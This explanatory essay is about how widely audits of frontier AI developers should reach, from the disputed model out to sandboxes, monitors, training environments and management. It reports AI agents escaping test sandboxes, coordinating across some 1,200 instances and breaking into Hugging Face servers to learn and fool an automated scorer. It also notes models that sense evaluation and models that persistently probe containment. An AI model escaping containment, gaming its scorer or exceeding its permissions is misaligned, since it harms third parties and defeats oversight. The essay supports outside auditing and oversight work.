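# The scope of audits of frontier AI developers: the disputed system alone, or the infrastructure around it

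## What an audit of an AI developer examines

In an audit of an AI developer, an outside party uses non-public information to check the developer's claims about the safety of its systems, or to check how it runs them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, usually called frontier AI, and hold most of the evidence about them. How much of the company an audit should cover is still unsettled.

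A developer might test the hacking skills of an AI agent, a model that can run commands and operate software over many steps. The test should take place on a closed set of computers, but the agent could get out and break into another company's servers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents of roughly this kind at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The most notable is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

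An auditor who arrives afterwards could examine only the model, running similar tests to see how readily it strays from its assigned task. She could also examine the test environment to learn why there was a way out, the monitors to learn whether an alert went off, and the staff who set up the test and should have read the alert. The disputed system is the model or product that someone has raised a concern about. Adjacent infrastructure is whatever surrounds that system and can affect its safety: tools, permissions, test environments, monitors, servers, suppliers, and the procedures for running them.

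The scope of an audit affects what the developer repairs. An audit of the model alone might correctly establish that the agent attacks outside computers whenever it can reach them, but not explain how it could reach them. If the audit covers only the environment, the developer might close the gap that gave the agent access but leave its tendency to attack unchanged, so the agent could attack again if it found another gap.

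### The layers of a developer's operation

During a training run, the developer's software adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the model does well at its training tasks. The run shapes what the model tends to do, and auditors can find out when a tendency appeared by examining checkpoints, the copies of the model that the developer saves along the way. Training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. Charnock and colleagues point out that the final checkpoint may show no trace of behaviour that an evaluator could have seen halfway through. They also cite a measurement of how often o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, remarked that it might be under evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning, an increase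 that an auditor with only the released version could not see.

The finished model is the version that the developer puts to use, and its trained refusals of dangerous requests are the first barrier against misuse. There are usually several such versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from more than twenty organisations, describes developers as running internal research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even an audit of the model alone therefore has to specify which versions it covers.

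Developers then give the model standing instructions and connect it to tools such as web search or a program that runs code. The instructions shape how it behaves, and the tools determine what it can affect. The same checkpoint can become more or less dangerous when the developer switches on a new tool. Brundage and colleagues note that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once other software chains many of its actions together, while a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk under strong controls. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

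Permissions determine which actions an agent may take, and test environments (often called sandboxes) confine it to machines where a mistake does little harm. Together they limit the damage when the model misbehaves and nobody notices. The use of sandboxes varies even within one company. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reports that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents.

Filters immediately block certain inputs and outputs, while monitors scan the record of an agent's activity and flag anything suspicious. Together they catch some of the harmful activity that the model and its permissions don't prevent. A monitor can fail by not covering the activity, by covering it but missing the harm, or by raising a flag that reaches a reviewer too late. An auditor could easily overlook late review, and Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic itself has not extensively evaluated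 the human-review stage of its monitoring.

All of this runs on servers, and their security protects the weights from theft and tampering. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors, so an auditor may learn little about the danger from examining a well-defended public product. Records of computing use also help an auditor spot a training run or an internal deployment that nobody mentioned. Suppliers provide some of the data centres and much of the software, so a weakness in a supplier's product can weaken the developer's own security.

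The last layer is management decisions about who may launch a training run, release a model, grant an exception or respond to an alert. These decisions determine whether staff use the other safeguards as intended. They also affect how much an auditor should trust everything else she reads, since a safety document is less reliable if its writer was under pressure to meet a release date. Brundage and colleagues group all these layers under three headings (models and systems, computing hardware, governance) and want the lead auditor to examine all three.

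### Evaluation, audit and embedded assessment

In a model evaluation, the evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and analyses its responses to find out what it can do (such as write a working exploit) or what it tends to do (such as deceive or cut corners). The results hold for the conditions of the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it is very difficult to make such results informative about any other setting.

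An audit also examines the developer's claims and practices. Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into evaluation, which measures or analyses some property, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. In one of their sample findings, the auditor reports that three weeks of testing through an API (a programming interface for sending requests to the model from outside) produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In another, the auditor reports having reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its procedure for approving a release.

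The three-week test is hardly more than a model evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call it an audit. They still count it as one, at the lowest of four levels of assurance. At the second level, an audit lasts months and covers company practices more broadly, and at the third, the auditor has authority to examine any system, process or decision. In this scheme, an auditor who wants to be surer about the company has to look at more of it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues did not think the top two levels were feasible yet.

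An embedded assessment is an audit by outside evaluators who work inside the developer, usually at its offices, with access close to an employee's. They can try out the live systems, question the people who run them, read internal documents, and compare what they learn from each. Charnock and colleagues date the first one to March 2026, when METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit) sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's system for monitoring internal agents. The exercise revealed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

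The word "embedded" already covers arrangements that give auditors less access than employees have. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce described six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises, due to start in December 2026, and said its access would not be comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's first round of such agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. It seems safest to take "embedded" to mean only that auditors work on the developer's premises, and to check separately what they can access.

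Audits also differ in what triggers them. A routine audit happens on a schedule or at a fixed point such as a release, while a for-cause audit starts from a particular incident, complaint or suspicion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a routine exercise, which METR intends to repeat periodically and calls "entity-based rather than model-specific". METR and Redwood Research carried out a for-cause audit when they spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues want major releases as well as serious incidents to trigger a review, and a release can trigger one without any complaint or suspicion.

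The parties to a routine audit can agree on its scope before anyone is under suspicion. A for-cause audit starts with a disputed system, and the auditor must decide, before she knows where the fault lies, how much else to examine.

### Four things that "scope" can mean

Strictly, the scope of an audit is the set of systems, practices and questions that the auditor may examine, and the period they cover. Access is the evidence the auditor may use within that scope. People arguing about audits tend to use "scope" to mean scope in this sense, access and the rules on publication, which makes it hard to tell what they disagree about.

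The scope of an audit includes what the auditor examines (which models, which of the surrounding layers, and over what period) and which questions she asks about them. Two auditors could examine the same monitor, one to learn whether it would catch an agent sabotaging its own work, the other to learn whether the company's published figures about it are true. New questions can also arise when the systems under examination haven't changed. Krywko recounts in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that embedded evaluators should confirm whether companies had really slowed their development of more capable models. An auditor could answer that question about pace without learning whether any given model is safe.

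The evidence in an audit could include model weights, internal test results, transcripts, incident reports and conversations with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her nothing, because she mainly needs people. He is probably exaggerating about the documents, since evaluators have found problems in transcripts. But a developer could give an auditor access to every layer and still prevent her from doing her job properly by keeping the engineers away.

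Auditors can also be limited in what they publish. Charnock and colleagues set out options ranging from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a detailed report. Developers have kept considerable control over publication. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside testers to get the company's written approval before they publish. Under Amodei's more generous proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, doubted that this distinction would hold and expected politics and commerce to drive redactions.

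An audit can be wide on one of these and narrow on another. In the Transluce pilot, the evaluators will read the raw reasoning text of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. But they will use this evidence to examine only selected tests that OpenAI runs after training to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They may not publish results on internal-only models, so the public will learn least about the models that outsiders have no other way to test. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted results.

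METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was nearly the opposite, with a broad subject but limits on disclosure. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of information about how it used and monitored AI, but the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Calling either exercise "broad" or "narrow" without specifying in what respect would be only half right.

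### Who conducts audits in late 2026

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Nonprofits such as METR, Redwood Research and Transluce do much of the prominent work, and SecureBio specialises in biological risk. Government bodies in Britain and the United States also test models before release. Consultancies have begun to do this work too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company. NPR called this the field's first embedded partnership, although METR had spent three weeks at Anthropic half a year earlier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors.

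Most earlier outside work consisted of evaluating models through an interface before release. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that few assessments covered safeguards around the model or the company's safety culture. OpenAI's November 2025 account mostly matches these findings. It describes outside testing of early checkpoints since GPT-4, sometimes with deeper access, such as to versions with fewer safeguards or to the model's raw reasoning. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating experiments that needed a large laboratory's equipment.

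Short deadlines have narrowed these evaluations as much as limited access has. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to evaluate Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, in five business days and reduced what it would assess, but it had only four.

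## Five ways to draw the line around a disputed system

An auditor can't examine everything around a disputed system in four days, and probably can't in three months, so she needs a rule for choosing what to examine. Accountants, payment-card companies and nuclear inspectors have written such rules, and people working on AI have proposed others. Most of these rules apply one of five tests to each component: where it is (location), whether the disputed system relies on it (dependence), whether it could affect that system's security (connection), whether it is evidence about something the developer has claimed (claim), or whether the developer runs it (organisation).

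### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent that writes and runs software. One customer complains that the agent, while fixing a bug, logged in to a server that nobody had assigned to it. The customer heard nothing for two days. The developer's published safety document says that a monitor flags any attempt by the agent to reach a machine outside its sandbox, and that a staff member reviews the flag within an hour.

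The disputed system here is the agent, meaning the model and its standing instructions. Ten components surround it:

- The sandbox is the closed set of machines where the agent runs its commands.
- The billing server counts how much each customer uses the agent. It shares a network segment with the agent and the sandbox, so the three can exchange traffic without passing through a firewall.
- The monitor runs on a separate network and scans the activity of both the agent and the company's support chatbot. The developer publishes a single detection rate for the two together.
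- The review team reads the monitor's flags and can suspend the agent.
- The training environment includes the scoring program that rewarded the agent during reinforcement learning.
- The release pipeline is the software that copies finished versions from the training environment to the live service.
- The hosting company, an outside firm, owns the data centre and administers the servers.
- The testing contractor, also an outside firm, tested the agent before release through an ordinary customer account, which the developer has since closed. The safety document cites its results.
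- The support chatbot is a second model, on a network of its own.
- The research model is for the company's own scientists. Its machines stand in the same hall as the agent's but have no network link to them.

### Location

Under the location test, a component is in scope if it is inside the same physical or network boundary as the disputed system, whatever it does. Nuclear inspection relies partly on this test to define a "site", and so does PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) puts a machine in scope if it shares a network segment with one that stores, processes or transmits card data. On a "flat" network, which has no internal barriers, a single machine with card data therefore brings all the others into scope.

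An auditor can apply this test with little more than a network map. The developer can't exclude a machine by calling it harmless, so the audit covers the billing server as well as the sandbox. Including the billing server makes sense if an attacker could use it to reach the agent, but the server is unlikely to explain the customer's complaint.

The test leaves out most of what might explain the disputed system, because the monitor, the review team and the training environment are all on other networks. The result also depends on which boundary the auditor picks. If she draws the line at the walls of the hall, the research model is in scope but the monitor still isn't. A developer could take a machine out of scope just by moving it. Network boundaries can also be misleading. The Council points out that machines that look separate on a diagram may be virtual machines running on the same hardware,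 which could provide a path between them.

### Dependence

A component passes the dependence test if the disputed system can't do its job, or can't meet the developer's commitments, unless that component works properly. Accountants use a similar test when they examine companies that provide services to other businesses. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination, an outside accountant reports on a company's controls, which are its measures for preventing or catching problems. The company first describes its own system, following criteria such as those in *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2022), published by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Frontier developers already undergo these examinations. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* tells business customers that its products are covered by a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which means the accountant checked both the design of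 the controls and how well they worked.

Suppliers complicate the scope of an audit because a company may depend heavily on controls that they operate. *AI 18*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors in the United States, sets out two ways for accountants to handle this ("AI" here stands for "auditing interpretation"). With the inclusive method, the company's description includes the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor examines them. With the carve-out method, the description and the examination both exclude the supplier's controls, and the report has to say so. The PCAOB wrote its guidance for controls over financial reporting, but the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) confirms that management has the same choice in SOC 2.

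A company that carves a supplier out of an audit still has to describe what the supplier does, although it doesn't usually have to name it. If the company conceals a supplier that matters, the auditor may have to issue a qualified or adverse opinion, meaning that the description is unfair in some respect or as a whole. OneTrust's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025), for example, states that the software company uses a supplier for cloud hosting and managed databases, and that the supplier's controls are necessary, alongside OneTrust's own, for OneTrust to meet its commitments.

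The audit firm Schellman gives the difficulty of getting a supplier's full cooperation as a reason to carve the supplier out. The supplier is generally not the auditor's client, so the PCAOB tells an auditor using the inclusive method to work out whether she can get the evidence and a signed statement about the supplier's controls.

For the coding agent, drawing the line by dependence puts the sandbox, the monitor, the review team and the hosting company in scope, unless the developer carves the hosting company out. In a routine audit a carve-out may be tolerable, since customers can ask the hosting company for its own report. After an incident, it could exclude the part at fault. An auditor who suspected the hosting company's administrators could write only that she hadn't examined them, because the developer had excluded them. If AI audits borrow the two methods, it would probably be better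 for the auditor to choose between them.

Suppliers have suppliers, so this test also needs a stopping point. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider how closely the companies interact and how important the processing is, which leaves a lot to judgement. A system's dependencies can also change. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft added OpenAI as a supplier for some services of Copilot, its AI assistant. As a result, OpenAI's servers can now handle requests that Microsoft's own servers would handle by default. A list of dependencies made in May would not have included OpenAI's servers.

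Even a complete and current list would leave out the billing server, which could harm the agent but does nothing for it. It would also leave out the training environment, including the scoring program, which the agent no longer needs but which may explain its behavior.

### Connection

Under the connection test, a component is in scope if it could affect the disputed system's security, whether or not the system needs it. PCI DSS has the most developed version of this test, which starts with the cardholder data environment. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) defines this environment as the components, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, plus any components with unrestricted connectivity to components that do.

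Around this core the PCI Security Standards Council places a second category, "connected-to" and "security-impacting" systems. A machine belongs in it if any of the following is true:

- It can reach the core, directly or through another machine.
- It can change how the core is set up or protected.
- It provides the core with a security service, such as managing logins or filtering traffic.
- It supports one of the standard's other requirements, for example by storing logs.
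- It separates the core from everything else, as a firewall does.

A machine is out of scope only if it is outside the core and none of these applies. The Council recommends assuming that everything is in scope until verified otherwise. A connection counts even if it permits only one narrow kind of traffic. A machine that is in scope may not have to meet every requirement of the standard, but somebody has to work out which ones apply.

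A company can shrink the scope by putting up barriers, which the Council calls segmentation. The barriers must be strong enough that an attacker with full control of an outside machine couldn't affect the security of the core. Testers must try to break through them at least once a year, or every six months at companies that provide services to others. The company draws the line and documents its reasons, and the assessor must then confirm that the line is right. This gives the assessor more control than an accountant has over a carve-out.

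The Council also gives an example that fits the shared monitor well. A company has an office network, a card environment, and shared services that both use, such as logins, backups and monitoring tools. The shared services are in scope because they serve the card environment. The office network stays out of scope as long as tests show that nobody can use the shared services to get from it to the card data. By the same reasoning, the developer's monitor is in scope, and the support chatbot stays out unless it could reach the agent through the monitor.

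The rule has grown since 2017. Version 4.0 of the standard made explicit that it covers components, people and processes that "could impact the security of the CDE", the cardholder data environment (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022). The consultancy Crowe's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* adds that version 4.0 brought source-code repositories and other software deployment tools into scope. The obvious equivalent at an AI developer is the release pipeline. A later revision changed the wording again, to cover whatever could affect the security of the card data itself, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*. This probably makes it easier to know where the scope ends, because attaching more systems can expand an "environment" without changing the data.

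Businesses have found the breadth of this test hard to accept. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Assessor Viewpoint Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, the assessor Jacob Ansari describes clients who object that proper segmentation is too hard and gets in the way of business. According to the same interview, many organisations had never thought of their administrators' workstations as in scope. The Council insists on this breadth because attackers commonly break into a system that the company considered out of scope and then work their way towards the card data.

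An agent that breaks out of its sandbox complicates the test, because the danger then comes from the disputed system itself. The auditor has to check which systems the agent could reach, in addition to those with access to it. The Council's 2017 wording already covers connections "to or from" the core, so it would need little change. But it excludes public networks such as the internet, and the server in the customer's complaint might well be on one.

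The larger weakness is that security is only part of safety. The training environment passes the connection test because someone who tampered with it could alter the next version of the agent. But that is a reason to check who can log in there, which an auditor could do fully without looking at what the scoring program rewards.

### Claim

Under the claim test, a component is in scope if it provides evidence for or against a stated safety claim. The auditor starts with a claim in the developer's safety document and works back to whatever would show it to be true or false. Part of Brundage and colleagues' scheme works this way. From their second level of assurance up, auditors check most or all of a company's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's first embedded assessors, has its own claim-based design.

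Each part of the developer's claim in the example requires different evidence. The sandbox's logs show when the agent tried to get out. The monitor's records show whether it raised a flag, and the review team's records show how long the flag waited. The testing contractor's results are the developer's reason for believing the whole claim. The auditor also needs some records from components she would otherwise have no reason to examine. She can use the release pipeline to check whether the contractor tested the version that customers now use. The monitor's published detection rate combines two products, so she needs the chatbot's figures to separate them.

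This is the only one of the five tests that brings the contractor fully into scope. The contractor has no link to the live agent, which runs without it. It also isn't the auditor's client, so she may have the same difficulty as an accountant with an uncooperative supplier. For such cases, the PCAOB suggests that an auditor send her questions through the company in between, have another auditor do the work, or visit the supplier herself.

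The claim test gives an auditor an unusually clear stopping point: she has finished when she knows whether the evidence supports the claim. Its weakness is that the developer usually writes the claims. The same thing happens in accounting, where the PCAOB's sample report states that the company's management specified the objectives against which the auditor judged its controls. If the safety document had also said that the agent rarely tries to leave its sandbox, the training environment would be in scope. A developer can keep that environment out of scope by saying nothing about this, so companies could benefit from claiming as little as possible. Brundage and colleagues partly address the problem by having auditors also judge a company against regulations and industry practice, using criteria that the auditors choose.

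### Organisation

The organisation test puts everything the developer runs in scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk across the whole company:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development
- unintended system behaviour, such as an agent deleting critical files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

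They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every entry except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. They deliberately left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

They mainly argue that a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier one that only staff use, or test a configuration that the developer changes a week later. The report would be accurate, but anyone who took it as a verdict on the company would be wrong.

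How much of the company an audit covers depends on which of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) it reaches. The paper describes its cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What she can detect | What she can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks with one system through an API, some documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
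| AAL-2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, samples of internal logs, incident records, staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas she didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, the internals of all models, authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
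| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, short-notice inspections, tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 is barely an organisation-level audit, because the auditor's conclusions about the company cover only its procedures as applied to the one system she examined. Brundage and colleagues place METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach this level. Everything the company does becomes in scope by default only at AAL-3, and even then they wouldn't expect a very sceptical party to rely on the result when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for that situation, for example if the United States and China agreed on safety standards and each suspected the other of cheating. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2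 to become achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

Brundage, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, makes a broader case, for regulation as well as audits. Some of his reasons concern what examining a single system would miss. For instance, how quickly a company installs security updates affects every system it has. It can also be impossible to tell from a model's output whether that output did harm. Someone using a model to look for flaws in an open-source program may be its maintainer or an attacker, and the company can find out which only if it has people who investigate accounts.

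He also thinks that companies are easier to keep track of than systems. By his count, each leading developer had publicly updated its safety policy at most four times but had launched more than four systems in the same period. Auditors with limited time may learn more by checking whether a company follows its policy, since the answer covers all its systems. It is also often arbitrary whether two versions count as the same system. If OpenAI gave its Deep Research product far more computing power, for example, it would be unclear whether the result was a new system. A company is easier to identify because it has a legal identity and an address.

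His most convincing reason, at least for an audit that follows an incident, is what he calls the Volkswagen problem. Volkswagen designed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An auditor who suspects something similar can't settle the matter by testing the system harder, because she doubts it is the system the company really uses. She needs evidence from outside the system, such as what managers told the engineers to do.

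The best objection starts from the shortage of auditors that Brundage also cites. If a team has six weeks, reviewing the company's policies leaves less time for the coding agent. A policy review also reveals least about a company that has good policies and staff who sometimes ignore them. Brundage concedes that auditors can't really know whether a company follows its policy without digging into the details at least some of the time. At AAL-2, auditors have to assume that the areas they didn't sample resemble the ones they did, which is hard to defend after an incident.

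Accountants' practice gives the objection some support. A SOC 2 examination generally covers a particular system, and the accountant's report lists the tests and their results, as the US Department of Labor comparison shows. The related SOC for Cybersecurity examination generally covers an organisation's whole programme for managing cybersecurity risks, and its report gives the accountant's opinion but doesn't list tests or results. This wider report is for general readers, who may not want those details, but it gives them less evidence to check if they doubt the conclusion.

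The objection seems right about any rule that would require auditors to examine the entire company after every complaint, but it is much weaker against a rule that only permits them to. An auditor at AAL-3 is allowed, but not required, to examine everything. She could spend most of her six weeks on the coding agent and look elsewhere when the evidence gave her reason to.

### Where the tests disagree

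The table below applies each test to the hypothetical developer. The location test uses the network segment as its boundary. "Records" means that the auditor may see the relevant records but may not examine the component generally. "Dealings" means that she may examine only how the developer chose and supervised an outside firm.

| Component | Location | Dependence | Connection | Claim | Organisation |
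|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billing server | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared monitor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review team | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training environment | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Release pipeline | No | No | Yes | Records | Yes |
| Hosting company | Its hardware only | Yes, unless carved out | Yes | No | Dealings |
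| Testing contractor | No | No | No | Yes | Dealings |
| Support chatbot | No | No | Only if it can reach the agent | Records | Yes |
| Research model | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The sandbox is the only component that every test includes without conditions. The organisation test covers the most components, but it covers outside firms poorly because the developer doesn't run them. Accountants address this problem in a SOC for Cybersecurity examination by holding management responsible for every control in the company's security programme, including those that a third party carries out. An AI audit could adopt the same rule, though the auditor would still need the hosting company to grant access.

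Four of the five tests include the monitor in the audit. They differ in how much of the chatbot they also include, which could matter a great deal to a developer that regards the chatbot as a separate business. The dependence test includes none of it. The connection test requires the developer to show that the chatbot can't reach the agent, after which the auditor examines the chatbot no further. The claim test gives the auditor only the chatbot's monitoring figures. Only the organisation test would allow the auditor to ask whether the chatbot itself is safe.

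Which test works best depends on what went wrong, and the auditor doesn't know that when she chooses. Suppose the monitor flagged the agent's login at once, but the chatbot was producing so many flags that the review team took two days to reach that one. Every test except the location test would take her to the review team, where she would see the backlog. Suppose instead that the contractor had tested an older version of the agent, which stayed inside its sandbox. The claim test would lead her straight to the version mismatch. Under the connection test she could examine the release pipeline, but she'd be looking for ways someone could tamper with it and might never compare version numbers.

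The fault might also lie in the scoring program, if it rewarded the agent for finishing a task by any route, including through other people's servers. The auditor would have no reason to open the training environment under the location, dependence or claim tests. She could open it under the connection test, where she would ask about logins. Only the organisation test lets her ask what the program rewarded and whether the company also used it to train the research model.

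## The case for extending the audit

The argument for letting an auditor look beyond the disputed system has four premises:

- How much harm a model does depends on its surroundings as well as on the model.
- Outsiders can't reliably reproduce those surroundings.
- A narrow scope lets the developer steer the auditor away from the fault.
- Tests of the final checkpoint miss what happens during training and internal use.

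Most of the public evidence dates from 2026, and a large part of it comes from the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in began during a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software. In each task, the agent receives a description of a flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran the test on several models in July 2026, without some of the safeguards of its public products, to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents escaped their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

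*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through the package service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them.

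Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could describe the scope and terms of their work in outline, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report.

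METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how far they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, and they had to request data from OpenAI's infrastructure rather than look it up themselves.

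They traced much of the trouble to how OpenAI had set up the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, and an agent with an impossible task tends to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and the shared package service let them find one another.

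OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers failures that lay outside the investigators' scope. The company had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. Its staff also had warnings in late May, when one team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but according to the OpenAI technical report, the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

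### The same model in different surroundings

The most direct evidence for the first premise comes from a test that OpenAI built after the incident to measure how readily a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reported that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). If so, an auditor who tested the model only as customers use it could have been badly wrong about how it would behave in an internal test.

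The figure comes from OpenAI alone, and the word "can" suggests a favourable case more than an average. The outside investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims. But even a tenfold difference would be enough to support the premise.

OpenAI also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The June alert is another reason for doubt. The security tool had worked, and responders had even found the message board, but the run continued. An auditor who examined only the model and its monitors would have missed this failure, because it lay in a decision by the people who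 read the alert.

Other companies' incidents involved simpler faults. Charnock and colleagues describe three at Anthropic, in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and got into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic did not notice at first. In August 2026 the press reported that a similar misconfiguration had let one of Meta's models compromise another company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that both companies acknowledged such break-ins during pre-release testing. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier that the company had tested, whereas at Anthropic and Meta part of the barrier was missing. An auditor who studied only the models could miss the misconfiguration.

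A critic could reply that the model is the part that keeps changing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. This is roughly the reverse of the hundredfold comparison, because the barrier stayed much the same and the difference came from the model. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers also said that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

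This is a good argument against auditing only the infrastructure, but it doesn't refute the premise. The flaws in the package service did little harm until a model was persistent enough to find them, and the model's persistence would have done little harm without the flaws. It therefore makes no sense to ask which caused most of the damage. An auditor who wants to know whether similar damage could happen again has to examine both.

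### What two evaluators found from the inside

Charnock and colleagues doubt that an auditor could rely on a copy of the system's surroundings, built by the developer for her to test from her own office. She would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original, which keeps changing as the developer retrains models, gives them new tools and permissions, and updates the environments in which they run.

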